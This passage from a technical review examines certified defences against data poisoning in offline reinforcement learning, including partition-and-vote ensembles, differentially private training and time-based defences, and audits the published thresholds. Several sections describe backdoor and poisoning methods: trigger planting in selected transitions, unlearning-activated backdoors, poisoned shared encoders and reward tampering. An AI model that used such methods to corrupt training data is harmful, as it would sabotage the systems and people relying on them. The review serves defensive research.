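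Averaging several networks per partition might also help, since some of COPA's Freeway subpolicies failed to learn. Each vote would depend less on the randomness of a single training run, and a poisoned trajectory would still affect only one vote.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on the robustness any method could achieve, even with better voting. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict correctly at some input, the conjecture is that no learner trained on N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones at that input, up to a constant factor left unspecified. Beyond that number, an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed could make the learner do no better than guess.

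When the evidence that distinguishes two possible worlds is rarer, a learner needs more data and an attacker has to change less of it. Suppose that in one world cars hit a delivery robot that steps out in front of them, in the other they stop, and only one logged trajectory in 500 shows the robot stepping out. A learner then needs hundreds of trajectories for a good chance of seeing even one that distinguishes the two worlds. In a log of 100,000, an attacker only has to rewrite about 200 trajectories to make the dangerous world look exactly like the safe one, and no algorithm could then tell them apart.

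Wang and colleagues prove this relationship for any pair of data distributions. They prove the conjecture itself in three idealised settings: classes that form perfectly separate clusters, unrelated inputs whose labels the learner must memorise, and classes with bell-shaped distributions.

If the conjecture holds in general, partitioning and voting is already close to the best possible defence. Training N/n classifiers on n samples each gives a threshold that is a fixed fraction of N/n, as long as the winner has a clear lead. Overlapping training sets and run-offs can improve only the constant factor. Such an improvement, for example doubling a threshold from 10 to 20, is consistent with the conjecture and may still matter in practice.

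The conjecture concerns one prediction at a time, so its closest equivalent for policies is per-state action stability. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned samples may be unable to affect many test inputs at once. An attacker who needs wrong actions at many states faces the same difficulty, but if a single wrong action can ruin an episode, robustness may be limited by the state whose correct action takes the most data to learn. The formal conjecture also assumes independent samples and a fixed correct label, neither of which is guaranteed in a log of behaviour.

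### Learners that need less data

The conjecture suggests that finding learners that need smaller partitions would be a more direct way to strengthen certificates. Wang and colleagues tried this by training for longer and using stronger *data augmentation*, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. The improved classifiers matched the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. This allowed more partitions at the same accuracy, which roughly doubled the tolerated attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB. These gains are far larger than those from either change to the voting.

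A second experiment supports the same conclusion. An earlier defence, which classified images by their nearest neighbours, tolerated many more poisoned images than partitioning did when low accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues reached similar robustness by using a nearest-neighbour learner on each partition, so the earlier defence had apparently done better because its learner needed little data.

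Wang and Feizi turned the idea into a rule of thumb that sets the number of partitions to the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one classifier needs for acceptable accuracy. They found that voting does not reliably make up for weak classifiers. On the reduced ImageNet, a single network trained on all the data was 52.5 per cent accurate. With three partitions, the classifiers averaged 32.9 per cent and the vote reached only 35.9 per cent. With 16 partitions, the vote fell to 18.3 per cent, and the certificate could never exceed eight images out of 1.28 million.

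The same experiments show how far actual resistance can exceed a certificate. Wang and Feizi used 1,281 poisoned images to plant a backdoor triggered by a single black pixel. The backdoor succeeded 67 per cent of the time against the single network and 0.35 per cent of the time against the ensemble trained on 16 partitions. But the protection depended on the attack. With a large black square as the trigger, a backdoor planted with 384 poisoned images succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the same ensemble.

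For COPA, the rule of thumb suggests training one DQN policy on a five-hundredth of the Freeway log, about 244 trajectories, to see how well it plays. This test would take little compute, but Wu and colleagues do not report it. If the policy plays well, 500 partitions would raise the ceiling from 25 to 250 trajectories, or 0.2 per cent of the log. Augmenting the game frames might allow still smaller partitions.

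Trusted data could also help. Gosch and colleagues distinguish data known to be clean from data that may be poisoned. A laboratory that recorded 1,000 trajectories itself and downloaded 10,000 more could train every subpolicy on all the trajectories it recorded and partition only the downloaded ones. The proof still holds because the attacker cannot alter the shared data.

### Tests on policies

Nobody appears to have tested overlapping training sets, run-offs or the search for data-efficient learners on partitioned trajectory logs, even in 2025 and 2026. Adapting overlapping sets and run-offs only requires replacing images with trajectories, so the obstacle is computing time more than theory.

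Certificates that use each voter's internals are further from practical use. They could avoid heavy partitioning, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed for flipped labels. But the same researchers report that existing bounds on how far poisoning can move an ordinary network's parameters become meaningless within a few training iterations, especially with many classes. Training a DQN on millions of samples takes far more iterations than that.

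*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) reports the closest recent experiment with policies. In its setting, many agents train a shared policy online without revealing their trajectories, and some agents may be malicious. A hash of each agent's ID assigns it to a group, each group trains a policy, and the policies vote. For continuous actions, which COPA cannot handle, Fang and colleagues replace the vote with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. They prove that an attack can move this point only a limited distance if the number of malicious agents is less than half the number of groups. In tests on three simple control tasks, the ensemble under attack earned about as much reward as an ordinarily trained policy without an attack, if each group also used a robust method to combine its agents'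 updates.

The experiment uses non-overlapping groups and no run-off, so it tests neither improvement. But hashing by participant would also make sense for public robot datasets. A contributor who uploaded 1,000 poisoned trajectories would affect only one subpolicy, whereas hashing each trajectory separately would probably let them affect all 50. With hashing by participant, the certificate would count contributors, so an attacker could get around it by opening enough accounts.

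## Certificates from differentially private training

COPA requires a finite set of actions, and its return bound covers only short episodes from one starting state in a deterministic environment. In 2025 Liu and colleagues presented a method without these restrictions. Partitioning lets each poisoned trajectory affect only one subpolicy, whereas in their method every training run can draw on the whole log, but any single item has only a limited influence on the result.

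### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a way of learning from sensitive records, such as patients' files, without revealing whether they include any particular person. It requires random training, so the same log can produce many different policies, each with some probability. Changing one item in the log may shift these probabilities only slightly. A training procedure M is (ε, β)-differentially private if

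Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] + β

for every set S of possible policies and every two logs D and D̃ that differ in one item. (Most papers write δ for β, but δ already stands for the failure probability of the certificates.) With ε = 0.01 and β = 0, changing one item makes any outcome at most about 1 per cent more or less likely. The same limit applies to anything people later do with the policy, such as playing a game and recording the score.

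An attacker who changes r items can turn D into D̃ in r steps, changing one item at a time. Each step multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so r steps multiply it by at most e^(rε). This extension is called *group privacy*. The term β also grows, to β(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) applied this to poisoning. It proves that when an attacker wants to reduce a nonnegative quantity, changing k training items can lower its expected value by a factor of at most e^(kε). A policy's return is such a quantity for an attacker who wants the policy to fail.

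### Clipping and noise

A neural network learns by computing a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a small batch of data at each step. To protect individual transitions, Liu and colleagues use the sampled Gaussian mechanism, which changes this step as follows:

1. Put each transition in the batch with a small probability q.
2. Compute a gradient for each transition, and shorten it to length C if it is longer. This is called *clipping*.
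3. Add up the gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC in every direction.
4. Adjust the network using the result.

Inserting or deleting one transition changes the sum by at most C, which is half a standard deviation of the noise when σ = 2. The sum changes only when the batch includes that transition, which happens in about one step in 62,500 with batches of 32 from a log of 2 million transitions.

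Clipping transitions individually gives little protection against a poisoned trajectory that contains 2,000 of them, so Liu and colleagues borrow a method from federated learning, where many users train a shared model. They draw some trajectories at random, train a separate copy of the current policy on each, and clip the total change in each copy to length C. They then average the changes and add noise. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already adapted this method to logged trajectories, but for privacy rather than robustness.

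The choice of privacy unit matters when one contributor supplies many trajectories. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the group privacy guarantee then weakens in proportion to the number of trajectories. Clipping each contributor's combined influence would avoid this, much as hashing by contributor does for partitioning. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses user-level privacy to derive certificates against a number of malicious users.

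### The bound on expected return

Suppose returns lie between 0 and b. The expected return is then the area under the curve that gives, for each value t, the probability of a return above t:

J(π) = ∫₀ᵇ Pr[return of π > t] dt.

Write ε_r and β_r for the privacy parameters after r changes. Rearranging the definition of privacy gives, for every t,

Pr[return of π̃ > t] ≥ e^(−ε_r) · (Pr[return of π > t] − β_r).

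Integrating both sides from 0 to b gives the bound:

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε_r) · (J(π) − b·β_r).

Suppose a game has returns between 0 and 40, and training produces policies that earn 16 on average, with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.00001 for one changed trajectory. For r = 70 changed trajectories, ε_r is 0.7 and β_r is about 0.001, so the expected return is at least 0.497 × (16 − 0.04), or about 7.9. Each additional changed trajectory lowers the bound by about 1 per cent. The calculation needs no search through possible episodes and works equally well with random environments and continuous actions, but the trainer must still run the policy to estimate J(π).

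Liu and colleagues get their best results from a variant called Rényi differential privacy. Instead of the worst ratio between two probabilities, it limits an average of the ratios raised to a power α, which gives less weight to rare outcomes. Its bound simplifies to

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε_r) · J(π) · (J(π)/b)^(1/(α−1)).

If ε_r is 0.5 at α = 11, the same game has a bound of 16 × 0.607 × 0.912, or about 8.9. Each value of α gives a valid bound, so the trainer can try many values and keep the highest bound.

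Negative returns weaken the guarantee. Liu and colleagues bound the positive and negative parts separately, because an attacker can make bad outcomes more likely as well as good ones less likely. If a policy's good episodes add 150 to its average return and its bad episodes subtract 10, then with ε_r = 0.7 and β_r = 0 the bound is 0.497 × 150 − 2.01 × 10, or about 54.

### The condition for a stable action

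For per-state action stability, let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained policy prefers the winning action at some state, and p₂ the same probability for the runner-up. In the simplest case, where β = 0, r changes can lower p₁ by a factor of e^(rε) and raise p₂ by the same factor. The winner therefore stays ahead if

r < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

Liu and colleagues apply the equivalent condition for Rényi privacy and search for the largest r that satisfies it. This part of their method still requires a finite set of actions.

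The trainer does not know p₁ and p₂, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the votes of 50 trained policies, which they call instances. They use a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂. With so few votes, these limits are far from the observed vote shares, which reduces the number of changes that can be certified. In the earlier Freeway vote of 38 for forward, 8 for wait and 4 for back, the observed shares are 0.76 and 0.16. With ε = 0.01, those shares would certify 77 changes, but the confidence limits at δ = 0.001, about 0.52 and 0.39, certify only 13.

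If all 50 instances agree, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.85, which is enough to certify robustness to 87 changes in this example. With 500 unanimous instances, the certificate would cover 206 changes. The number of certified changes is not capped at half the number of instances, and a larger log directly increases it because each item then enters fewer batches.

### Results in Freeway and Breakout

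The logs hold 2 million transitions per game. Liu and colleagues compare their method with PARL, COPA's simplest voting rule, using 50 subpolicies and the same logs. For DQN, the average returns and thresholds were:

| Game | Training | Return without poisoning | Mean threshold, trajectories | Mean threshold, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway | σ = 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
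| Freeway | σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway | σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Freeway | PARL | 16.4 | 10.1 | none |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout | σ = 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Breakout | σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Breakout | PARL | 325.7 | 6.6 | none |

Private training's returns are close to PARL's at σ = 2 in Freeway and σ = 1.5 in Breakout, so those are the rows to compare. Its threshold there is almost six times PARL's in Freeway but only slightly higher in Breakout. Both methods' returns are about a sixth lower than those of training without noise.

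With C51, the compared policies are poorly matched in return. In Breakout, Liu and colleagues describe a private policy that earns 270.4 as comparable in performance to PARL, which earns 330.1. That private policy has a mean trajectory threshold of 9.3, against PARL's 6.3. The private policy with σ = 1 earns 369.0 and has a threshold of 3.9. Interpolating between the two private policies at PARL's return gives a threshold of about 6, so the private policies' advantage over PARL disappears.

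The abstract's claim of certificates five times larger refers to the highest threshold at any state, which was 66 against 13 in Freeway and 99 against 25 in Breakout. The threshold at a typical state can be much lower. In Breakout the mean is 7.6, so at most one state in 13 can have a threshold of 99.

In Freeway, raising σ from 1 to 3 triples the trajectory threshold and lowers the return by less than one crossing. Noise reduces the return far more in Breakout, where C51's return fell from 389.3 without noise to 102.7 at σ = 2.

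The results also depend heavily on the privacy analysis. When Liu and colleagues used the standard (ε, β) definition instead of the Rényi version, the mean trajectory threshold for DQN in Freeway at σ = 2 fell from 58.7 to 0.7. At σ = 3, the threshold under the standard definition was 20.0, about twice PARL's at a similar return. In Breakout, it was at most 0.1 at every noise level, compared with 6.6 for PARL.

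This method introduces transition-level certificates, but trajectory-level certificates already provide much of the same protection. An attacker who edits r transitions changes at most r trajectories, so a trajectory threshold of r also covers r edited transitions. Training designed for transitions raises the number of covered edits to about two and a half times that threshold in Freeway at σ = 2, but hardly raises it in Breakout. The two kinds of training use different algorithms, but Liu and colleagues list only one return for each noise level, so it is unclear which algorithm the return describes.

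### Half Cheetah

Half Cheetah has continuous actions, so only the return bound applies. Ordinary training earned 96.5, and private training earned 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as σ rose from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues also attacked the policies with σ = 2, by replacing the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers or by reversing their signs. They ran each attack 150 times:

| Attack | Poisoned trajectories | Average return | Lowest return | Certified bound on the expected return |
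|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 200 of 2,000 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 400 of 2,000 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 200 of 2,000 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 400 of 2,000 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

The certificate guarantees 56 per cent of the return when a tenth of the log is poisoned, and 27 per cent when a fifth is. The attacks did much less damage than the certificate allows for, but they changed only rewards and did not adapt to the defence. A stronger attack might reduce the return closer to the guaranteed minimum.

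### 7.17 per cent against 0.008 per cent

In Liu and colleagues' best-known comparison, their method keeps at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned, whereas COPA does so with 0.008 per cent. These percentages differ about 900-fold, but they refer to different logs. Their log has 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is 70 of them. The COPA figure apparently comes from the original log of 121,892, where 0.008 per cent is about ten. Measured in trajectories, the improvement is therefore about sevenfold. For Breakout, the figures are 2.05 per cent (about 75 trajectories) for their method and 0.0075 per cent (about 16) for COPA.

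Even these counts are not quite comparable. COPA counts each alteration twice, so the Freeway figures would be 70 and five for an attacker who only alters trajectories. However, altering a trajectory removes one clipped contribution and adds another, which can shift the sum by 2C. The usual privacy analysis covers insertions and deletions, so if Liu and colleagues used it without adjustment, their 70 would also be halved, to 35 alterations.

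The guarantees also differ. COPA's bound is the lowest return in one repeatable 400-step episode, where the clean return is at most about five crossings. The other bound is an average over full episodes and training runs. The threshold comparison of 58.7 to 10.1 is fairer because it uses the same log, the same number of trained policies and nearly the same return.

### One policy or an average of many

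The return bound averages over the randomness of training, so it does not guarantee the return of any particular trained policy. For example, a lower bound of 8 on the expected return after poisoning would hold even if half of the training runs produced policies that earn 16 and the other half produced policies that earn nothing. A user who trains only once could therefore deploy a policy that earns nothing.

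Voting does not solve this, because Liu and colleagues' return bound covers only a single randomly trained instance. A poisoned trajectory can affect each of fifty instances trained on the same log, so in the simplest analysis ε is 50 times larger for a policy that depends on all of them. Their action-stability certificate describes a different policy, the one that follows the most probable vote.

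The stability certificate has a related gap because it shows only that the winning action remains the most probable one after poisoning, perhaps by 51 per cent to 49. At that margin, the majority vote of 50 instances trained on the poisoned log would go to the other action about four times in ten. The guarantee is exact only for an ideal vote among infinitely many instances. The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each state separately, so a 2,000-step episode could contain two false certificates on average.

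The return bound has a statistical problem too. Liu and colleagues estimate J(π) from 500 returns, ten from each instance, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With m independent returns, this inequality limits the error in the estimated distribution to

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

which is 0.087 for m = 500 and δ = 0.001. The resulting lower bound on the average is what remains if the best 8.7 per cent of returns count as zero. The inequality in the paper has the wrong sign and would give an upper bound, though this may be only a misprint.

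The 500 returns are not independent, because an instance that trained well will tend to do well in all ten of its episodes. One valid approach is to average the ten returns of each instance and treat the results as 50 independent values. The margin then rises to 0.276, so the best 27.6 per cent of instances count as zero. If the return bound fell by a fixed percentage for each poisoned trajectory, this correction alone would reduce a tolerable poisoning size of 70 trajectories to about 43. Training more instances and playing fewer episodes with each would make this reduction smaller.

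### The effect of many changes at once

A more serious doubt concerns the group privacy calculation. Liu and colleagues build on their earlier certificate for classifiers, *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, 2023). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) found an error in the earlier proof, which assumes that r changed items together move the sum of gradients by at most C, when they can move it by up to rC. The 2026 paper corrects the bound by dividing the noise level by r. It also derives a tighter bound that accounts for how many changed items are likely to fall in the same batch.

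Liu and colleagues do not state whether their 2025 thresholds use the faulty theorem. For transitions, using it would make little difference, because with 146 poisoned transitions among 2 million, a batch of 32 contains at least one about once in 430 steps and almost never contains two.

For trajectories, however, a threshold of 59 on Freeway may be impossible. Liu and colleagues report that they chose q to give batches of 32, which may mean 32 trajectories. If so, and an attacker inserts 59 into the Freeway log, each step draws about two poisoned ones. At σ = 2, these can shift the sum by about one standard deviation of the noise. Over ten steps, the shifts add up to about 19C, while the noise partly cancels and grows to only about 6C. The total shift is then about three standard deviations, but a unanimous vote of 50 can certify a shift of only about one. The threshold would therefore be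 impossible after ten steps, and training a DQN normally takes many thousands.

The two Breakout thresholds are also puzzling because they are almost identical, even though training with equal batch sizes would draw each trajectory about 550 times as often as each transition. An unreported setting, such as a much lower sampling rate for trajectories, might explain both results. The lead over COPA is uncertain until someone recalculates the trajectory thresholds.

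Nobody appears to have published a direct successor for policies since the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper's tighter analysis certified higher accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than either the original or the corrected Rényi calculation. Applying that analysis to Liu and colleagues' policies would require the number of training steps, which they do not report.

### A return bound for partitioning

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also shows that partitioning is itself a form of private training. Suppose a trainer picks one of u subpolicies at random. Inserting or deleting r trajectories changes at most r subpolicies, so the choice falls on a changed one with a probability of at most r/u. In the notation above, ε_r is 0 and β_r is r/u, and the bound on expected return becomes

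J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − b·r/u.

This gives partitioning a return bound that needs no search and also works with random environments and continuous actions. The bound can be improved, because the worst an attacker can do is reduce the r best subpolicies to a return of zero. If 50 subpolicies are equally good, their average return stays at or above half its original value until more than 25 trajectories have changed, or 2.6 per cent of the smaller Freeway log. That is fewer than the 70 that Liu and colleagues report, but the bound does not depend on noise or on a disputed privacy calculation. However, the user must run a single random subpolicy, which may play worse than the vote. Neither COPA nor Liu and colleagues' comparison includes this bound.

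## Attacks that the certificates do not cover

The certificates for partitioning and for private training both assume a limit on how much of the log an attacker changes. Recent attacks change a far larger share of the log than COPA could certify against in its original experiments, and some attacks do not change the log at all.

### Too many trajectories

An attacker who alters 0.1 per cent of the Freeway log that Wu and colleagues used changes about 122 of its 121,892 trajectories. COPA counts this as a poisoning size of 244, but with 50 subpolicies it can never certify more than 25. Even if the 122 trajectories land in partitions at random, about 46 of the 50 partitions will contain at least one. The attack might well fail, because each partition would still hold more than 2,000 clean trajectories, but counting votes cannot prove that it would.

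Recent attacks on offline reinforcement learning change far more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, planted a backdoor by editing 5 per cent of the transitions in logs of simulated robots. They first trained a network to estimate returns, then picked the transitions where its estimates were furthest off, because these influence learning the most. In each, they set one state feature to an uncommon but valid value, which acts as the trigger. They also replaced the action with a similar but worse one and attached a high reward.

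The table shows the returns of policies trained with CQL (conservative Q-learning), an algorithm that lowers its estimates for actions unlike those in the log:

| Robot | No trigger | Trigger every 50 steps | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 3,176 | 3,166 | 452 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 4,266 | 3,669 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 1,930 | 1,377 | 33 |

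The damage depends on how often the trigger appears. On Walker2d, a trigger every 10 steps removes 87 per cent of the return, but one every 20 steps removes only 8 per cent. The damage also depends on which transitions the attacker edits. When Zhao and colleagues edited a random 5 per cent instead, Walker2d still earned 2,972 with the trigger every 10 steps. Editing the top 10 per cent lowered this return to 213, but it also lowered the return without the trigger to 2,382, which a trainer might notice.

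An attacker who edits 5 per cent of the transitions can alter nearly every trajectory. If the attacker chose the transitions at random, an episode of 100 steps would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of containing no edits. The transitions that Zhao and colleagues target may be concentrated in fewer episodes, but probably not in so few that a certificate for 25 trajectories would cover the attack.

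*UBA-ORL* (2026) poisons 10 per cent of the log in five of its six main experiments and 15 per cent in the sixth. Its backdoor becomes active when the trainer *unlearns* some of the data, which in these experiments means retraining the policy without that data. COPA's certificates cover small-scale unlearning because it is a form of deletion. If the threshold at a state is 14, removing up to 14 trajectories cannot change the action there. An attacker who can get several per cent of the log removed can far exceed that threshold.

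### Many episodes from one contributor

A contributor to a public dataset can often upload a thousand episodes almost as easily as ten, in which case the number of trajectories is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

Partitioning by contributor solves this by counting attackers instead of episodes. Fang and colleagues, whose federated method works this way, prove PARL's threshold formula with malicious agents in place of trajectories. For continuous actions, they prove that r malicious agents among u groups can move the combined action by at most

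2w(u − r) / (u − 2r),

where w is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack. Suppose 50 groups propose steering angles within 3 degrees of the combined angle. Ten malicious agents can then move it by at most 8 degrees. With only five groups and two malicious agents, the limit is 18 degrees, which may be too loose to be useful.

The experiments use many more malicious agents than the theorem covers. By default, 9 of 30 agents are malicious and there are five groups, so even a unanimous vote is certified against at most two malicious agents. If the groups are equally large, on average between four and five of them contain a malicious agent. The ensemble still kept the full reward of 500 in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, under an attack that reduced a single robustly trained policy to 101.4. Voting alone cannot explain this result, because the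 ensemble failed when each group simply averaged its agents' updates. Much of the protection must come from the robust averaging within each group, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Partitioning by contributor also works poorly when contributions are very unequal. If one laboratory supplies 40 per cent of a log, its partition holds at least that much, which leaves the other 49 partitions with an average of at most about 1.2 per cent of the log each, instead of the 2 per cent an even split would give.

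### Attackers with limited time

An attacker can open many accounts but cannot backdate them, so *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits when an attacker can act and allows any number of poisoned samples. It measures an attack by its *earliness*, the time from its start to the end of data collection, and its *duration*, the time between its first and last poisoned samples.

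The defence trains a new model every period, for example every month, on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the last τ models, so the winner is safe if it would still win even if all τ of those votes went to a rival.

Suppose 24 monthly subpolicies control the delivery robot. Twenty vote to wait, including the latest eight, and four vote to go. Waiting wins ties. If an attack began eight months ago, the 16 earlier subpolicies still give 12 votes for waiting and 4 for going. The attacker can raise the votes for going to 12 at most, which is a tie, so the robot still waits. An attack that began in the last eight months therefore cannot change the decision, however many trajectories the attacker uploaded. A unanimous vote would extend this to 12 months, so the maximum is again half the number of subpolicies.

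If the limit is instead on the attack's duration, the attack can happen at any time. An attack lasting τ months affects up to τ + n − 1 models, because each model learns from n months of data.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on classifying 191,939 news headlines from 71 months into 41 categories. With n = 1 and k = 24, they certified a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The defence takes little compute to train because the older models can be reused each month.

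It requires dates that the attacker cannot forge. The dates inside a robot's log are unsuitable because whoever writes the file can set them. The date on which a platform received the file is safer. The data must also arrive gradually, because a dataset uploaded all at once belongs to a single period and gets no protection. Wang and Feizi tested only headlines, and old data may cause more trouble for a robot if its hardware or the streets it drives on have changed.

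### Bounds for a corrupted fraction

Another line of work assumes that an attacker has corrupted some fraction ε of the trajectories, and bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. Zhang and colleagues proved such bounds in 2021 and Ye and colleagues in 2023. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, extended them to problems with more features than trajectories. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the shortfall in return over H steps is proportional to

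H³ · √(s·κ·ε),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here s is the number of features that matter, and κ measures how well the clean log covers the situations that the optimal policy would meet. The corresponding bound from Zhang and colleagues has the total number of features in place of s.

These bounds require a list of features for every state and action, supplied in advance, such that the expected reward and the probability of every next state are weighted sums of those features. No such list is known for Atari frames. A DQN learns its features from the log, which the attacker may have poisoned. The bounds also apply only to algorithms built around *robust regression*, a way of fitting weights that tolerates corrupted data.

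Even if the assumptions held, the trainer could not calculate the bound, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and κ depends on the unknown optimal policy. Liu and colleagues add that the shortfall from an unattainable optimal policy reveals little about the trained policy's return.

The bound would probably be too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee anyway. For a 30-step episode with ten relevant features, and with the missing constant and κ set to 1, the formula gives a bound of about 8,500 at ε = 0.01, although the shortfall can never exceed 30. The bound drops below 30 only if fewer than about one trajectory in eight million is corrupt. Tran and colleagues' best rate also depends on a regression method that is too slow to run in general. The squared error of their faster method grows with √ε instead of ε, and √ε is ten times as large at ε = 0.01.

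The theory still shows what is possible in principle. For a fixed level of damage, the number of corrupted trajectories can grow in proportion to the size of the logged dataset, whereas COPA can certify against at most half as many corrupted trajectories as it has subpolicies, however large the dataset is.

### Small changes to every reward

An attacker who tampers with the software that calculates rewards can slightly change every trajectory in the log. COPA would count this as a poisoning size of 243,784 for the Freeway log. Partitioning by contributor does not help if all contributors use the same software, and the statistical bounds fail because ε is 1.

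A limit on the size of each reward change offers some protection. If no reward changes by more than η, the recorded return of any policy over H steps is wrong by at most ηH. The best policy for the recorded rewards therefore earns at most 2ηH less than the best policy for the true ones. For η = 0.05, this bound is 3 points over 30 steps but 100 over 1,000.

This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy for the recorded rewards, which it rarely does with a fixed log. In practice, small changes to the data may do much more damage, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' attack.

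### Parts that the subpolicies share

Wang and Feizi's monthly headline classifiers all use the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn headlines into numbers, so the guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with RoBERTa. Robot policies that share a pretrained image encoder have the same weakness. An attacker who poisons the encoder can influence all 50 subpolicies without changing any trajectories. The attack will not be visible in the vote count, because if the encoder causes all the subpolicies to make the same mistake, the formula returns its highest possible threshold.

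The simplest solution is to use an encoder from a trusted source and leave it unchanged during training. If no single source is trustworthy enough, the trainer can divide the subpolicies among several encoders. Suppose 50 subpolicies are split evenly among five encoders and vote 38 for forward, 8 for wait and 4 for back, as in the earlier Freeway example. In the worst case, one bad encoder moves ten votes from forward to wait. Forward still leads by 28 to 18, so the action is still certified against up to 4 poisoned trajectories.

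Normalisation constants, which Levine and Feizi had to recalculate for each partition, can do even more harm when they apply to rewards. Suppose a trainer divides all rewards by the largest reward in the log, which is normally 10. An attacker who inserts one trajectory with a reward of 10 million makes every real reward a million times smaller than normal, and all 50 subpolicies may fail to learn. Fixing the constant in advance also prevents this when the range is known, as it is for pixel values.

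Choosing the training settings using the whole log is a subtler mistake. If a trainer tests several learning rates on the pooled data and two perform about equally well, one poisoned trajectory could change which one is chosen, and so change every subpolicy. Wu and colleagues took their settings from the published code of an earlier project. A trainer who needs to tune the settings can do so separately within each partition. The proof still holds because tuning is then part of the training algorithm. All the subpolicies share the same number of partitions, so the trainer should choose that number in advance or by using trusted data.

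### Triggers and disturbed observations

In their ImageNet paper, Wang and Feizi note that voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not work without the poisoned data. This is because a threshold can be calculated for any state, including one that contains the trigger. If that state's threshold is high enough, the poisoned policy takes the same action as the clean policy, which ignores the trigger.

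When Zhao and colleagues planted their trigger in randomly chosen transitions for Walker2d, the return fell by 15 per cent if the trigger appeared every 10 steps and by 48 per cent if it stayed on for 20 steps in a row. Some of that loss might occur even in a policy trained on clean data. Other triggers would clearly do harm without poisoning. For example, a sticker that hides a car from the camera can cause a policy trained on clean data to make a mistake, and the certificate then guarantees only that poisoning will not change that mistake.

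A threshold calculated without the trigger gives no protection when the trigger appears. Suppose 45 of the delivery robot's 50 subpolicies vote to wait when a car approaches. Waiting wins ties, so the threshold is 20. With a white sticker on the car, the scene looks less familiar, and the clean subpolicies would vote 30 to 20 for waiting, which lowers the threshold to 5. An attacker who inserts 12 trajectories cannot change the robot's action in the ordinary scene, but when the sticker is present, the attacker can change 12 votes from waiting to going, and going wins 32 to 18.

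The trainer cannot check that scene beforehand without knowing the trigger, but the robot can check its own votes as it runs. In this example, the vote for going has a threshold of only 6. The stability guarantee holds in both directions, so an attack of size 12 can change the action only at states where the running policy's threshold is below 12. A robot that stops or asks for help at every such state would catch every action the attack changed. This is practical only if thresholds are usually high. In Breakout they average about 2, so a policy with this rule would stop almost constantly.

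The return lower bound has no equivalent check. Wu and colleagues define it for a clean environment, so COPA-SEARCH never explores a state that contains a trigger. Liu and colleagues' bound also starts from the return the policy earns during testing, when the trigger is normally absent.

Neither method covers an attacker who disturbs only the policy's observations and not its training data. Earlier work by some of the researchers behind COPA certifies policies against small disturbances to observations. A certificate against poisoning applies to the observation the policy receives, whether or not that observation is accurate, so a user who expects both kinds of attack needs a guarantee that covers them together.

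### Logs recorded by a poisoned policy

Trained policies sometimes collect the training data for later policies, as they did for most of the public robot dataset that *Rollout then Recycle* describes. If an attacker poisons the data used to train the first policy, that policy may behave differently in many of the episodes it records. The new dataset can then differ from its clean version in far more trajectories than the attacker poisoned.

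Per-state thresholds can limit this spread. If every step in an episode has a threshold of at least K, an attack of size K on the first log cannot have changed that episode, assuming that chance events stay the same. Only the remaining episodes count as potentially poisoned.

Suppose a policy records 10,000 episodes of 30 steps each, and 99.9 per cent of the steps have a high enough threshold. If the weak steps are scattered at random, about 300 episodes contain at least one. If each of these episodes counts as altered, the second log has a poisoning size of up to 600, which is far too large to certify with 50 subpolicies.

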